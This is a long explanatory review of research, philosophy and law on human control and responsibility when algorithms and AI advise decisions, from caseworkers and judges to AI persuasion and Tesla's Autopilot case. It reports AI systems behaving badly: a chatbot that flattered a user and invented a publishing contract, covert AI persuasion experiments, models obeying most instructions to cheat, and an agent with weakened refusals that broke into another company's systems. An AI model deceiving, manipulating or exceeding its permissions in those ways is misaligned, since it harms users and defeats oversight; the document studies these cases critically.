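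Caseworkers can also lose accuracy by rejecting good advice. In a randomised experiment, caseworkers at nonprofits in Los Angeles answered difficult questions that clients might ask. Those without a chatbot got 49 per cent right. Suggestions from a chatbot that was at least 96 per cent accurate raised this by 27 percentage points, to about 76 per cent. If the caseworkers had accepted every suggestion, they would have scored at least 96 per cent, so they lost about 20 points by relying on their own judgement. The same caution would have been more useful with the worst version of the chatbot, which was right only 53 per cent of the time.

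### How advice changes the weight people give to evidence

Advice can affect a decision even when the person doesn't simply adopt it. In 2021, Ben Green and Yiling Chen published an experiment in which members of the public made simulated government decisions, some with the help of a risk assessment. The assessment changed how much weight they gave to risk compared with other considerations. Ji cites the experiment in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (2026) as evidence that algorithms can reshape how people weigh evidence, confidence and responsibility. Green argued more broadly in 2022 that people cannot provide the oversight many government policies expect of them.

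Research on professionals supports the first of these conclusions better than the second. Stevenson and Doleac studied the introduction of risk scores for sentencing in Virginia. According to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?*, they found that judges gave longer sentences to people with higher scores and shorter ones to people with lower scores. But the judges were lenient towards young defendants despite their high scores, and they used the scores less over time. The judges were evidently still thinking for themselves, although the scores did not bring the gains in public safety that their designers had expected.

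Some judges may use extra information better than an algorithm does. *Man and machine* discusses a study of 62 judges, some of whom outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. The less successful judges were significantly more likely to jail defendants with an out-of-state address, which was not a particularly good predictor of pretrial misconduct. Both groups overrode the algorithm, but the better judges seem to have used more relevant evidence. The sample is too small to show how common such judges are.

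*Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) argues that most studies wrongly treat a judge's willingness to follow an algorithm as a fixed trait, when it also depends on the design of the experiment. How often judges in one court override an algorithm may therefore be a poor guide to what the same judges would do under another procedure.

The most detailed evidence on recruiters comes from *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a European Commission Joint Research Centre study by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues. In the summer of 2023, they recruited 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany. Each professional chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums or decided how much of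 a loan to pay back. The professionals earned more if they chose people who had done these tasks well.

About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw recommendations from a "generic" AI, which strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. Gaudeul and colleagues told this last group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate, but the professionals were just as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one.

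Participants did not follow either AI very closely. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher than the other's, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. Most would have earned significantly more by following every recommendation. Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias.

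Yet the advice changed who got the jobs and loans. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. With the fair AI they no longer did, and the generic AI led them to discriminate against both women and Italians. People can thus reject much of an AI's advice and still make decisions that, overall, reflect its bias. The professionals' own preferences had about the same influence with either AI as without one, which suggests that the AI's bias was added to theirs.

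The Commission's EU Policy Lab (2025) concluded from the study that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may perpetuate it. The results support this for the kind of oversight in the experiment, where each professional reviewed one pair of applicants at a time. Someone who reviewed all the decisions together could have seen the bias against women much more easily.

Gaudeul and colleagues also interviewed 13 of the professionals, who wanted clearer guidance on when to override an AI and feedback on whether their decisions had been right.

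Later work confirms Green and Chen's finding that algorithms can change how people make decisions, and extends it from members of the public to professionals. It gives less support to the idea that people can't oversee algorithms. Physicians and judges resisted some bad advice, but how much varied with the evidence they saw and the setting they worked in.

### Whether AI changes what people want

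A caseworker who caught every error could still lose control if years of risk scores led her to care more about preventing overpayments than about helping people in need. She would then be reliably achieving a goal she had not chosen. The experiments on professionals did not measure whether advice changes people's goals in this way. The nearest evidence comes from research on persuasion, which measures whether people agree with a policy, and that is not quite the same as wanting something.

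Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI systems with several kinds of human persuader. People in the UK rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after exchanging text messages with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes. Compared with a non-political chat, conversations with ordinary members of the public raised agreement by 4.7 points, those with elite debaters by 8.3 points, and those with AI systems by about 13 points.

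The AI systems' advantage seems to come from how much information they can supply. They made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI to the length and speed of human messages, the number fell to about 12, and the AI did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. Participants mostly could not tell which claims were accurate, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones.

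AI also affected how much people donated when they could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Professional fundraisers increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and an AI increased it by 21.3 pence. But when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants in the policy studies again after five to ten months, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

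Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested whether a chatbot could covertly change the views of people who were using it for their own purposes. They randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. Eight weeks of covert argument shifted opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for the single open conversation.

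The two sets of results are compatible. The open conversation in this experiment also had a large effect, so the covert chatbot's failure does not show that AI is bad at persuasion. People may rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot, and they can change the subject when they do. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because chatbots cannot force users into openly persuasive conversations. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) likewise argues that there is no evidence of such strong effects outside experiments, although covert persuasion would be hard to detect.

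A shift of 1 percentage point hardly threatens one person's control over their opinions. But if the shift were real and a chatbot had 10 million users, it would change the answers of about 100,000 people. The company behind the chatbot could therefore have some control over the overall pattern of answers, as a casino does. An algorithm that advises people at work has more opportunities to influence them than Velez and colleagues' chatbot did, because a caseworker may see its recommendation on every claim. Neither experiment can show whether this gradually changes the caseworker's goals.

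Changing someone's mind does not necessarily reduce their control. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which relies on deception. If a caseworker reads a good argument for changing her priorities and accepts it, she is still setting her own goals.

Some evidence suggests that AI persuades people mostly by giving them reasons. In *Just the Facts* (2026), an AI argued against conspiracy theories in conversations with people who took part in the research. A version that had no instructions to persuade and only supplied relevant facts and counterarguments reduced belief by 11.6 points, which was not detectably less than the persuasive version. Warning people that the AI would try to persuade them made no detectable difference either. However, people stay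 in control only if they can judge the reasons they are given, and Hackenburg and colleagues' participants mostly couldn't tell true claims from false ones. When users can't judge the reasons, their control depends on the honesty of whoever built or instructed the AI.

Warnings may help more in other settings. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that disclosing a chatbot's intent to persuade made it less persuasive, in an experiment on policy opinions with 1,500 people in the UK. One version of the disclosure quoted the chatbot's instructions, including one to hide its goal. People may discount an argument more when they learn that someone meant to deceive them, not just persuade them.

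*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic and outside researchers, examines ordinary use of AI. The researchers used AI to classify 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, during one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or lead her to adopt values that were not her own or act against her values. They call this "potential" disempowerment because a transcript seldom shows what happened afterwards.

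Severe potential for disempowerment was rare. The most common kind, a severe potential to distort beliefs, occurred in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe potential for disempowerment appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1 per cent of those about software.

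Some conversations showed signs of actual harm. Users sent partners or relatives messages that Claude had written for them, then regretted it because the words did not feel like their own. Sharma and colleagues found such distorted actions in 0.018 per cent of conversations and distorted beliefs in 0.048 per cent. They found no user who had clearly adopted values that were not her own, but this is weak evidence that it doesn't happen. They could detect such a change only if the user recognised it and mentioned it in the same conversation, and someone whose values had really changed might see nothing to regret.

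The classification is also fairly rough. Over 95 per cent of the AI's ratings were within one level of a human's, but the scale had only four levels, so a moderate case rated as severe would still count as within one level. The figures are more useful for comparing subjects than as exact rates.

Many of these users asked Claude to decide who was right in a quarrel or what to write to a partner. In a separate set of conversations, users rated the potentially disempowering ones more favourably than average. Asking for such advice can be an exercise of control, just as turning on cruise control is, and Sharma and colleagues accept that deference isn't always harmful. But a company that trains its chatbot to maximise immediate approval may encourage people to hand over decisions they later wish they had made themselves.

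Ji describes a case that shows how hard it can be to separate changed beliefs from changed goals. A security guard in Guangdong, China, showed his poems to a chatbot. Over several months, it praised them, claimed to have negotiated a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan, and gave him a time and place to sign it, but nobody came. He later took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou with more than 500 printed pages of the conversations. His plans had changed because he believed something false, so better information might have been enough to restore his control.

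### The person whom the decision is about

All the experiments on professionals measure how much control the person using the algorithm has. Ji argues that the focus should instead be on the person the decision affects. When a judge, doctor, caseworker or recruiter makes an important decision about someone, what matters most is whether that person can understand, question and reshape it. A caseworker may have excellent control over her use of a risk score while the claimant doesn't know the score exists.

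Average results can also hide what happens to particular people. The most successful caseworker in the 90 per cent example gets 930 of 1,000 decisions right. Suppose 50 of the claimants are self-employed and have irregular earnings, which the program treats as suspicious, and 35 of the 70 errors concern them. Only 30 per cent of them then get the right decision, compared with about 96 per cent of everyone else. This difference would not show up in the caseworker's override rate or her overall accuracy.

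A professional who is in control can sometimes protect the people she makes decisions about, but she may have other priorities. The recruiters and bankers whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed put their company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. The study interviewed only 13 volunteers, so it cannot show how common this is. Even if it is rare, a professional with perfect control over her decisions could use that control to carry out an unfair policy.

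A stronger objection is that claimants did not control these decisions before algorithms were involved, and shouldn't. A claimant who could determine the outcome of her own claim would be judging her own case. This is a good reason to deny her control in the sense that applies to Otto and his notebook, but not to deny her influence over the decision, such as a chance to correct a mistake in her file before her housing support stops.

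Researchers have proposed ways to give people this kind of influence. One is to explain to a claimant what would have to be different for her to receive support, such as having three months of regular payslips. Ji objects that such help usually begins after someone else has set the criteria. The self-employed claimant learns how to satisfy the program but gets no chance to ask why payslips should be the test of need. To change the test, she would have to reach the agency or company that chose it, because the caseworker usually has no power over it either.

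Listening to claimants can also improve the caseworker's results. Suppose 40 of her 70 remaining errors are wrongful refusals and 30 are wrongful payments. If half of the people she wrongly refused appeal successfully, the number of correct decisions rises by 20 to 950. The people she wrongly paid have no reason to complain, so appeals cannot replace her own checks. Appeals also help only those who have the time and confidence to make them, and Ji points out that disadvantaged people are the least able to cope with a wrong decision.

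## From control to responsibility

A claimant who loses her housing support because of a wrong risk score will want someone to answer for it. The caseworker may say she relied on the score, the agency may say it bought the program from experts, and the company may say the program learned its rules from old claims. The philosopher and former programmer Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that in some such cases nobody is responsible.

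### The argument for a responsibility gap

The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A person is responsible for what a machine does only if that person has enough control over it.
2. Nobody has enough control over some of the things that a learning machine does.
3. Therefore, nobody is responsible for those things.

A responsibility gap is a harm of this kind, for which no one can fairly be held responsible. Matthias calls a person responsible if she should be able to explain her intentions when asked, or if she deserves reactions such as resentment or praise. Responsibility requires control, which includes knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives.

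For ordinary machines, the operating manual determines who is responsible. The operator learns from it what the machine will do, so control passes from the manufacturer to her. Even a candle has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns down her house by using a candle carelessly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

A learning machine changes its own rules while people are using it, so no manual can list everything it will do. One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, and a system that learns by trial and error has to make some errors. In another example, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery, and runs into a small child. Operators cannot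 always step in, because some machines work too fast for them or have information they lack. Matthias thought that society could not give up such machines, and so would have to deal with the gap in its morals and laws.

### Whether the premises hold

People can control a pattern without controlling every case, as a casino does, although the second premise is plausible if controlling a machine means determining each thing it does. The lift company need not predict who will be stranded in order to add a rule that sends a lift to anyone who has waited five minutes. Suppose that of every 1,000 valid housing claims, 40 have a risk score above 80 and 120 have one above 70. If the agency lowers its threshold from 80 to 70, it cannot tell which additional honest claimants it will ask for documents, but it knows there will be about 80 for every 1,000 valid claims.

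Matthias anticipated this reply and answered that a statistical fact does not rule out errors, so it cannot determine who is responsible for one. This is true of any single error. But on Shepherd's account, all control is a rate of success, including a surgeon's control over an operation. A surgeon who loses one patient in 50 may not be to blame for any of the deaths, but she is responsible for deciding to operate at those odds. The agency is likewise responsible for its threshold and for the 80 extra requests it could foresee.

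Even when nobody has sufficient control of an outcome alone, several people together may have it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012) calls this the problem of many hands. Its main example is the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave massive overdoses to six patients in the 1980s, contributing to three deaths. The causes included software errors, poor testing, a badly designed interface and a weak response to reports of accidents. Investigators found it hard to blame any one person, but many people could have acted differently. Some philosophers therefore think AI produces too many responsible people rather than too few.

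The first premise needs a qualification about time. A drunk driver may have very little control over her car when she crashes, but she is responsible because she chose to drink when she knew she would be driving. Matthias conceded something similar in a footnote, where he allowed that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without advertising their dangers. He considered this a separate point, and doubted that a safer alternative would always exist. A benefits office usually has one, because the agency decided claims without the program before buying it and could do so again.

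How much control a responsible person needs also depends on what people want from them. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide the responsibility gap into four: gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility. A claimant might accept that nobody deserves punishment for her wrong score (culpability). She could still expect the caseworker to explain the decision to her (moral accountability), the agency to justify its use of the program to the public (public accountability), and the company to try to prevent the error from happening again (active responsibility). These duties require less control than blame does. For example, the caseworker can honestly explain the decision even though she could not have got it right.

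*Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* argues that a gap in blame is not always a problem. Matthias noted that when a remote-controlled vehicle falls into a hole on Mars through no fault of its operator, society bears the loss. Insurance or taxes could similarly compensate a claimant who was wrongly refused, though money alone would not tell her why she was refused.

### Meaningful human control

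The idea of meaningful human control comes from debates about autonomous weapons, in which campaigners and governments wanted people to remain responsible for decisions to kill. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to say exactly what such control requires. They build on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's philosophical theory of responsibility, from which Matthias also took his notion of control. They reach a more hopeful conclusion than Matthias because they treat the machine as part of the process by which people decide and act, much as the extended mind thesis treats a notebook as part of remembering. On this view, people can control what the machine does without directing each step, provided that the whole process meets two conditions.

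The first condition, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the facts that bear on those reasons. We test this by asking what the system would do if circumstances were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a program that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs and seemed to do it very well. But it was detecting the snow in the background of most wolf pictures, so it would have labeled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

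A risk score can fail in the same way. Suppose the score of 82 is high because the claimant is self-employed and has irregular earnings. To test for tracking, an investigator could change the file so that the claimant was plainly entitled, leave the earnings irregular, and see whether the score fell. If it stayed at 82, the program would be responding to the wrong thing. The tracking condition applies to the people and the program together, so the caseworker might correct for this. If she recognises self-employed claimants and disregards their scores, the office as a whole can track the right reasons even though the program does not.

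The condition does not specify whose reasons count. They might be the caseworker's, the agency's or those of the legislators who created the benefit, and these can conflict. A system can also be under meaningful human control and still serve a bad purpose. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. An agency that chose a score because it wrongly deterred self-employed people, and so saved money, would likewise have control and be to blame.

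The second condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also be in a position to understand that others may legitimately hold her responsible for those effects. Nobody meets the condition if, for example, programmers know a weapon's limits but think only the commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon.

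The benefits office could easily end up like this. The company's engineers may know that the score is unreliable for irregular earners, but assume that caseworkers will catch the mistakes. The caseworker knows that claimants will blame her, but believes that the score is accurate and may have no way to check. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a 2016 investigation showed that American judges were relying on risk scores without fully understanding how the program calculated them, partly because the method was a trade secret.

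Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think users have a duty to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and designers have a duty to make such checks possible. In the benefits office, the company would have to tell the agency which groups the score works badly for, and the agency would have to tell the caseworkers and give them time to act on it. Having a person "in the loop" does not help if she only presses a button when a light comes on.

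The wording of the tracing condition largely keeps it from rewarding ignorance, since a manager who never asked how the program works, but could have found out by asking, was still in a position to understand it. A more serious limitation is that one suitable person anywhere in the chain is enough. If a senior engineer at the company understands the score and accepts responsibility for it, the system can satisfy the condition even though the caseworker has hardly any control. Meaningful human control is therefore a much weaker requirement than control by the user, and it could hold even if Kono's claim were false. *Human-controllable AI* (Liu and Xu, 2025) reports that the term "meaningful human control" has no universally accepted definition.

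### Supervising a machine and choosing to use it

The philosopher Sven Nyholm thinks people who talk of a responsibility gap exaggerate how independently machines act. A self-driving car pursues goals and follows rules, but people give it the goals, watch what it does, and can stop or update it. Nyholm calls this a collaboration in which the machine defers to people, and compares it to a bank robbery by an adult and a child. The child may carry the gun and do most of the work, but the adult started the robbery and supervises it, so the adult is responsible.

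Some critics reply that machines lack the capacities needed to collaborate, and that people are responsible for them just as they are for any tool they use. On either view, the claimant would hold the people behind the machine responsible, but neither view settles which people. Nyholm suggests asking who can stop the machine, whose preferences it follows, who is best placed to observe it and who understands roughly how it works. In the benefits office, the answers involve different parties. The caseworker can overrule a score, the agency can stop using the program, and the company understands it and can update it. The questions therefore help to divide responsibility but do not identify one responsible person.

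The account is also less convincing when supervision is only nominal. In such cases, responsibility for the decision to use the machine matters more. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven point out that someone who settles a serious matter by tossing a coin has to answer for the result. She chose to toss it, even though she could not control how it landed. An agency that lets an unreliable program decide who keeps their housing support is in a similar position. Likewise, OpenAI did not direct the agent that broke into Hugging Face's systems, but it had weakened the agent's refusals and decided to run the test.

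This kind of responsibility depends on what people could have foreseen. The Stanford Encyclopedia discusses a programmer who released an experimental computer worm, a program that copies itself, and lost control of it when it spread much faster than he expected. Worms were then so new that it was debatable whether he had been negligent, but nobody could use that excuse today. Surprise at what learning machines do is also becoming a weaker excuse. Matthias's robot dog was never a good example of an unforeseeable accident, because if a philosopher could describe the accident in advance, so could the manufacturer.

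People who could answer for a machine may be able to avoid doing so. Almost 20 years after his original article, Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". On that view, the problem is more that nobody can hold the responsible people to account than that nobody is responsible.

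### Sharing responsibility across the system

A more radical proposal gives responsibility to people and machines together. Hanson (2009), in *Beyond the Skin Bag*, starts from the principle that responsibility for an act belongs to whoever or whatever performed it. Hanson argues that a student who finds a book through a library's online catalogue could not have done so without the database and the software, so the agent is all three combined. Hanson calls such a combination an extended agency and concludes that it bears the responsibility as a whole.

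In one example, a man provokes his victim into running into the street, where an accomplice kills the victim with a car. Hanson holds the two men and the car responsible together, because there would have been no killing without the car. Hanson does not claim that the car is guilty by itself, since it has no awareness or choice. Hanson thinks this also explains why the same woman has more responsibility when she drives a car than when she rides a bicycle, and far more if she becomes president and can order a nuclear attack. Each time, she is part of a different and more dangerous agency.

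The murder example shows only that the car was necessary, as were the road and the air the driver breathed, which Hanson sets aside as too constant or unimportant to mention. A simpler explanation of the woman's case is that people have to take more care when they can do more harm. Hanson's argument about systems that learn is better, because it may become impossible to separate what the people contributed from what the computers did. Even then, investigators can often establish who chose to install the system and who ignored the complaints.

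The philosopher Luciano Floridi uses the term distributed morality for the way many trivial acts can add up to something morally important. Heersmink describes Floridi's example of a credit card linked to a charity such as Oxfam. The bank gives the charity £15 when a customer opens an account, £2.50 if she uses the card within six months, and 25 pence for every £100 she spends. If 10,000 customers open accounts, use their cards within six months and spend £2,000 each, the charity receives £22.50 from each account, or £225,000 in all. Yet a customer who buys £20 of groceries adds only 5 pence, and may not be thinking of the charity.

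Harm can build up in the same way. For example, an engineer might leave out a field for self-employment, a manager might round the threshold down, and a caseworker might skip a phone call. Each act seems negligible, but together they may cause hundreds of people to lose their support. Floridi therefore judges actions by their effects on recipients rather than by the actors' intentions. This is a good way to notice such harms, but it does not establish who should answer for them.

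Heersmink replies that the credit card scheme seems to have no central controller whose intentions it carries out, so it is hard to regard the whole as an agent. Otto and his notebook are different, because together they carry out Otto's intentions. But even there, Heersmink holds only the central controller, the flesh-and-blood Otto, responsible. In a system with several people, the people can share responsibility with each other but not with the equipment. If a sailor forgets to calibrate a sighting instrument and the ship hits a rock, he may share the blame with the navigator and the captain. If the instrument was faulty and nobody could have known, none of them is to blame.

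However, the credit card scheme probably does have a controller. No customer controls the total donation, but the bank wrote the terms so that small purchases would add up to a large donation. A system that seems to run itself often follows a pattern that someone designed, and that person is usually the one to ask about it.

The main objection to blaming a whole system is that blame has no effect on most of it. Hanson points out that courts often break up an offending combination, for example by taking away a reckless driver's licence, just as parents take a toy from a child who misuses it. Heersmink answers that only the driver and the child suffer, because going unused does not hurt a car or a toy. Hanson also argues that punishment is irrelevant to who is responsible, since a criminal court decides on guilt before it considers a sentence. Courts do follow that order, but people hold others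 responsible partly to get an apology, an explanation or a remedy. A combination of a caseworker, an agency and a program cannot supply these, although the agency can, because it has a budget, an address and staff who can speak for it.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

The opposite danger is blaming someone who had very little control. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a moral crumple zone. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, this person takes the blame for a failure, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it at the expense of the nearest human operator.

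One of Elish's cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked its airspeed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots, who suddenly had to fly by hand, let the plane stall. Elish argues that accounts of the crash concentrated on the pilots' mistakes and gave too little weight to the automation, which had left pilots with little practice for such an emergency. The Therac-25 had similar effects on its operators. One testified that the machine produced so many cryptic error messages, most of them unrelated to patients' safety, that she had become used to them.

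The caseworker could easily become a crumple zone, because official policy says she makes the final decision. Suppose she has 400 minutes a day for 100 claims and spends two minutes on each. If a thorough check takes another 15 minutes, she has time for only 13 in the remaining 200 minutes. When one of the other 87 decisions is wrong, the agency can blame her because she signed it. It would be fairer to blame whoever set her workload. She would still be at fault if she had seen proof of self-employment in the file and ignored it.

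A moral crumple zone can conceal a responsibility gap, because when nobody is obviously to blame, it is easy to blame the person whose name is on the decision.

### How people assign blame

*Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) reports five online experiments on whom people blame when an AI system causes harm. Participants in the UK and the US read a short story in which an AI hacks into bank accounts after a user asks it for money. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how much the user and the AI had each caused the losses and how much each was to blame.

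In the second experiment, about 160 people read one of three versions of the story, with these average ratings:

| Version | User as cause | AI as cause | Blame for user | Blame for AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User orders the AI to hack banks | 82 | 62 | 87 | 47 |
| User asks for money, AI chooses to hack | 51 | 80 | 50 | 74 |
| AI chooses both the goal and the hacking | 48 | 78 | 49 | 73 |

People blamed the user most when the user had chosen the hacking, and the AI most when the AI had. Whether the AI had also chosen the goal made no significant difference. Choosing the means seems to matter more in these judgements than setting the goal, whereas Chin and colleagues' definition of control emphasises the goal. However, only the user who chose the hacking wanted a bank hacked, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the user's intention from that of the AI's autonomy.

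The third experiment swapped the roles, so that an AI asked a person for money. When the person chose to hack banks, participants gave the person a blame rating of about 94, compared with 74 for an AI that had made the same choice. When one party ordered the hacking and the other carried it out, participants blamed the human more, whichever role the human had. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see an AI as less free than a human to refuse an order.

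In the fourth experiment, the story included the company that developed the AI. In one version, the company had ignored a test showing that the AI could attack banks, and in the other it had not run such tests. Participants considered the developer an important cause in both. Adding the developer lowered their ratings of the user but hardly affected their ratings of the AI. Something similar happened in the last experiment, where the story divided the AI into a language model that made the plan and a tool that carried it out. When the user had asked only for money, blame for the user fell from 50 to 28.

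These results count against the idea that people see nobody to blame when a machine acts by itself. Participants readily blamed the AI and still looked for a human behind it. But blaming an AI does nothing for the victims, and the last result suggests that a user may escape some blame if the system merely sounds complicated. All five experiments used variants of one imaginary crime and measured opinions, which can be mistaken. A jury or the public might react differently to a real case.

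### Cheating through a machine

If people felt less responsible for what they did not control in detail, they might give up detailed control on purpose. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) found evidence of something close to this in *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*. Participants rolled a die ten times in private and earned one US cent for each point they reported. Honest reporting would earn about 35 cents on average, and always reporting a six would earn 60.

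In the first study, Köbis and colleagues randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to have a machine do it, with one of three ways of instructing the machine:

| How participants reported | Honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number on the die | About 75% |
| Chose example data to train the machine | About 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | About 15% |

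Someone who cheats by writing rules has to spell out the lie, such as telling the machine to report a six when the die shows a two, but someone who turns a dial towards profit does not. In a second study, with 801 participants, those assigned to the machine could choose whether to use it. About half did, and their results were very similar to those in the first study.

The people who used the dial had given up control over the individual reports, but they had chosen the machine's goal and could expect it to cheat for them. This indirect control was enough to make them responsible. The stakes were only a few cents, so the percentages may not apply to larger frauds. Still, the pattern is a reason to distrust anyone who sets a profitable goal and then claims not to have known the details. For example, a manager who tells an agent to "reduce payments by a tenth" can cause it to refuse valid claims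 without ever ordering it to.

A third study compared human and machine assistants, using instructions that 390 people wrote in ordinary language. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, and there was no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans. Three of the four AI models obeyed 98 per cent of the instructions to cheat fully, and the fourth obeyed 79 per cent. Human assistants were far more likely to refuse, although they earned more by complying. An explicit ban on misreporting, added at the end of the instructions, reduced the models' compliance more than any other warning. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may behave differently. But the result supports the assumption behind the shoe shop example, that an owner who replaces clerks with obedient machines loses people who might have refused.

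### What Kono's claim would justify

If one person could always control an extended mind alone, there would be no responsibility gap within it, because someone would always have the control that Matthias requires. Even then, a caseworker who has made the risk score part of her thinking would not necessarily be responsible for whatever she does with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists three conditions that most accounts of responsibility share: a causal connection to the outcome, knowledge of the possible consequences, and freedom to act otherwise. Control may provide the causal connection and perhaps the freedom, but it does not provide the knowledge, so even someone who alone controls a tool may have a good excuse if she could not have known what using it would lead to.

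The claim could also do harm if people accepted it too easily. The company could say that its score had become part of the caseworker's mind, that she alone controlled it, and that any complaint should go to her. The company would then be using a philosophical claim to make her a moral crumple zone.

If the claim is false, how much this excuses the person depends on which kind of control is missing. Lacking exclusive control excuses very little. In a driving-school car, the instructor's ability to brake does not excuse a learner who could also have braked in time. Lacking independent control excuses even less, since almost everyone depends on others' cooperation in almost everything they do. Lacking sufficient control is a much better excuse. The caseworker is not to blame for missing the error if nothing she could reasonably have done would have revealed it.

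The caseworker's excuse does not apply to anyone else. The agency chose the threshold and her workload, and the company decided what to tell its customers about the score. The claimant can therefore complain without first finding one person who was in control. She can ask the caseworker what was in the file, the agency why it chose that threshold, and the company what it knew about people with irregular earnings.

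## How courts and legislatures decide who was in control

A court has to decide who must pay a claimant, explain a decision that affected her or change it. Legislators and judges have no common definition of control for this purpose. Some laws assign responsibility based on who was steering at the time, and others based on who could alter the product. The European Union's highest court has had to decide whether a company that only calculates a score has made the decision that follows from it.

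### Who was steering

Under the UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a vehicle travels "autonomously" if it meets two conditions:

- Equipment of the vehicle is controlling it, and no individual is.
- No individual is monitoring the vehicle or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately in the driving.

"Control" here means control of the vehicle's motion. A woman who tells a car to take her to the museum does not control it in this sense, although she has set the goal. If she watches the road, ready to brake, the car is not travelling autonomously, even if its equipment does all the steering.

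The UK Parliament also set a test for self-driving vehicles. A vehicle passes if it is designed to travel autonomously and can do so safely and legally. The result can vary with place and conditions, so a car might pass on a motorway and fail in a city centre. Shepherd's measure of control likewise means little until someone specifies the circumstances.

Under the *Automated Vehicles Act*, a person in an authorised vehicle with its self-driving feature engaged may be its "user-in-charge", who has some protection from prosecution for what the vehicle does. She loses this protection if she deliberately interferes with the equipment so that the feature operates outside its authorised places and conditions. Like the drunk driver, she is then responsible because of an earlier choice, even if she is not steering when the car breaks the law. SHMA's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on*, a law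 firm's review, noted that the provisions were not yet in force a year after the Act passed.

Many cars have systems that only assist the driver, who is supposed to keep watching the road. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S equipped with one such system, Autopilot, in Key Largo, Florida. According to Insurance Journal (2026), he dropped his phone and bent to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour. It hit a parked SUV, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and severely injuring her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

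In August 2025, a federal jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) suggests that Tesla's strategy of blaming the driver may no longer persuade juries. McGee received most of the blame, but he did not become a moral crumple zone.

The percentages do not measure who was steering, since Tesla had no employee in the car and contributed only the design. *Benavides v. Tesla*, written by WSHB, a firm that defends companies, explains why the judge let the case go to a jury. Drivers could turn Autopilot on in conditions it was not designed for, and stricter limits on where it would turn on might have reduced foreseeable misuse. Tesla could therefore affect how often drivers misused Autopilot, much as a casino affects how long people play, while McGee controlled whether he looked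 at the road.

The British definition would probably not help McGee. When he looked away, nobody was monitoring the car, which is one of the two conditions for autonomous travel. But a car counts as self-driving only if it is designed to travel unmonitored and can do so safely, so a driver cannot make an assisted car self-driving by failing to monitor it.

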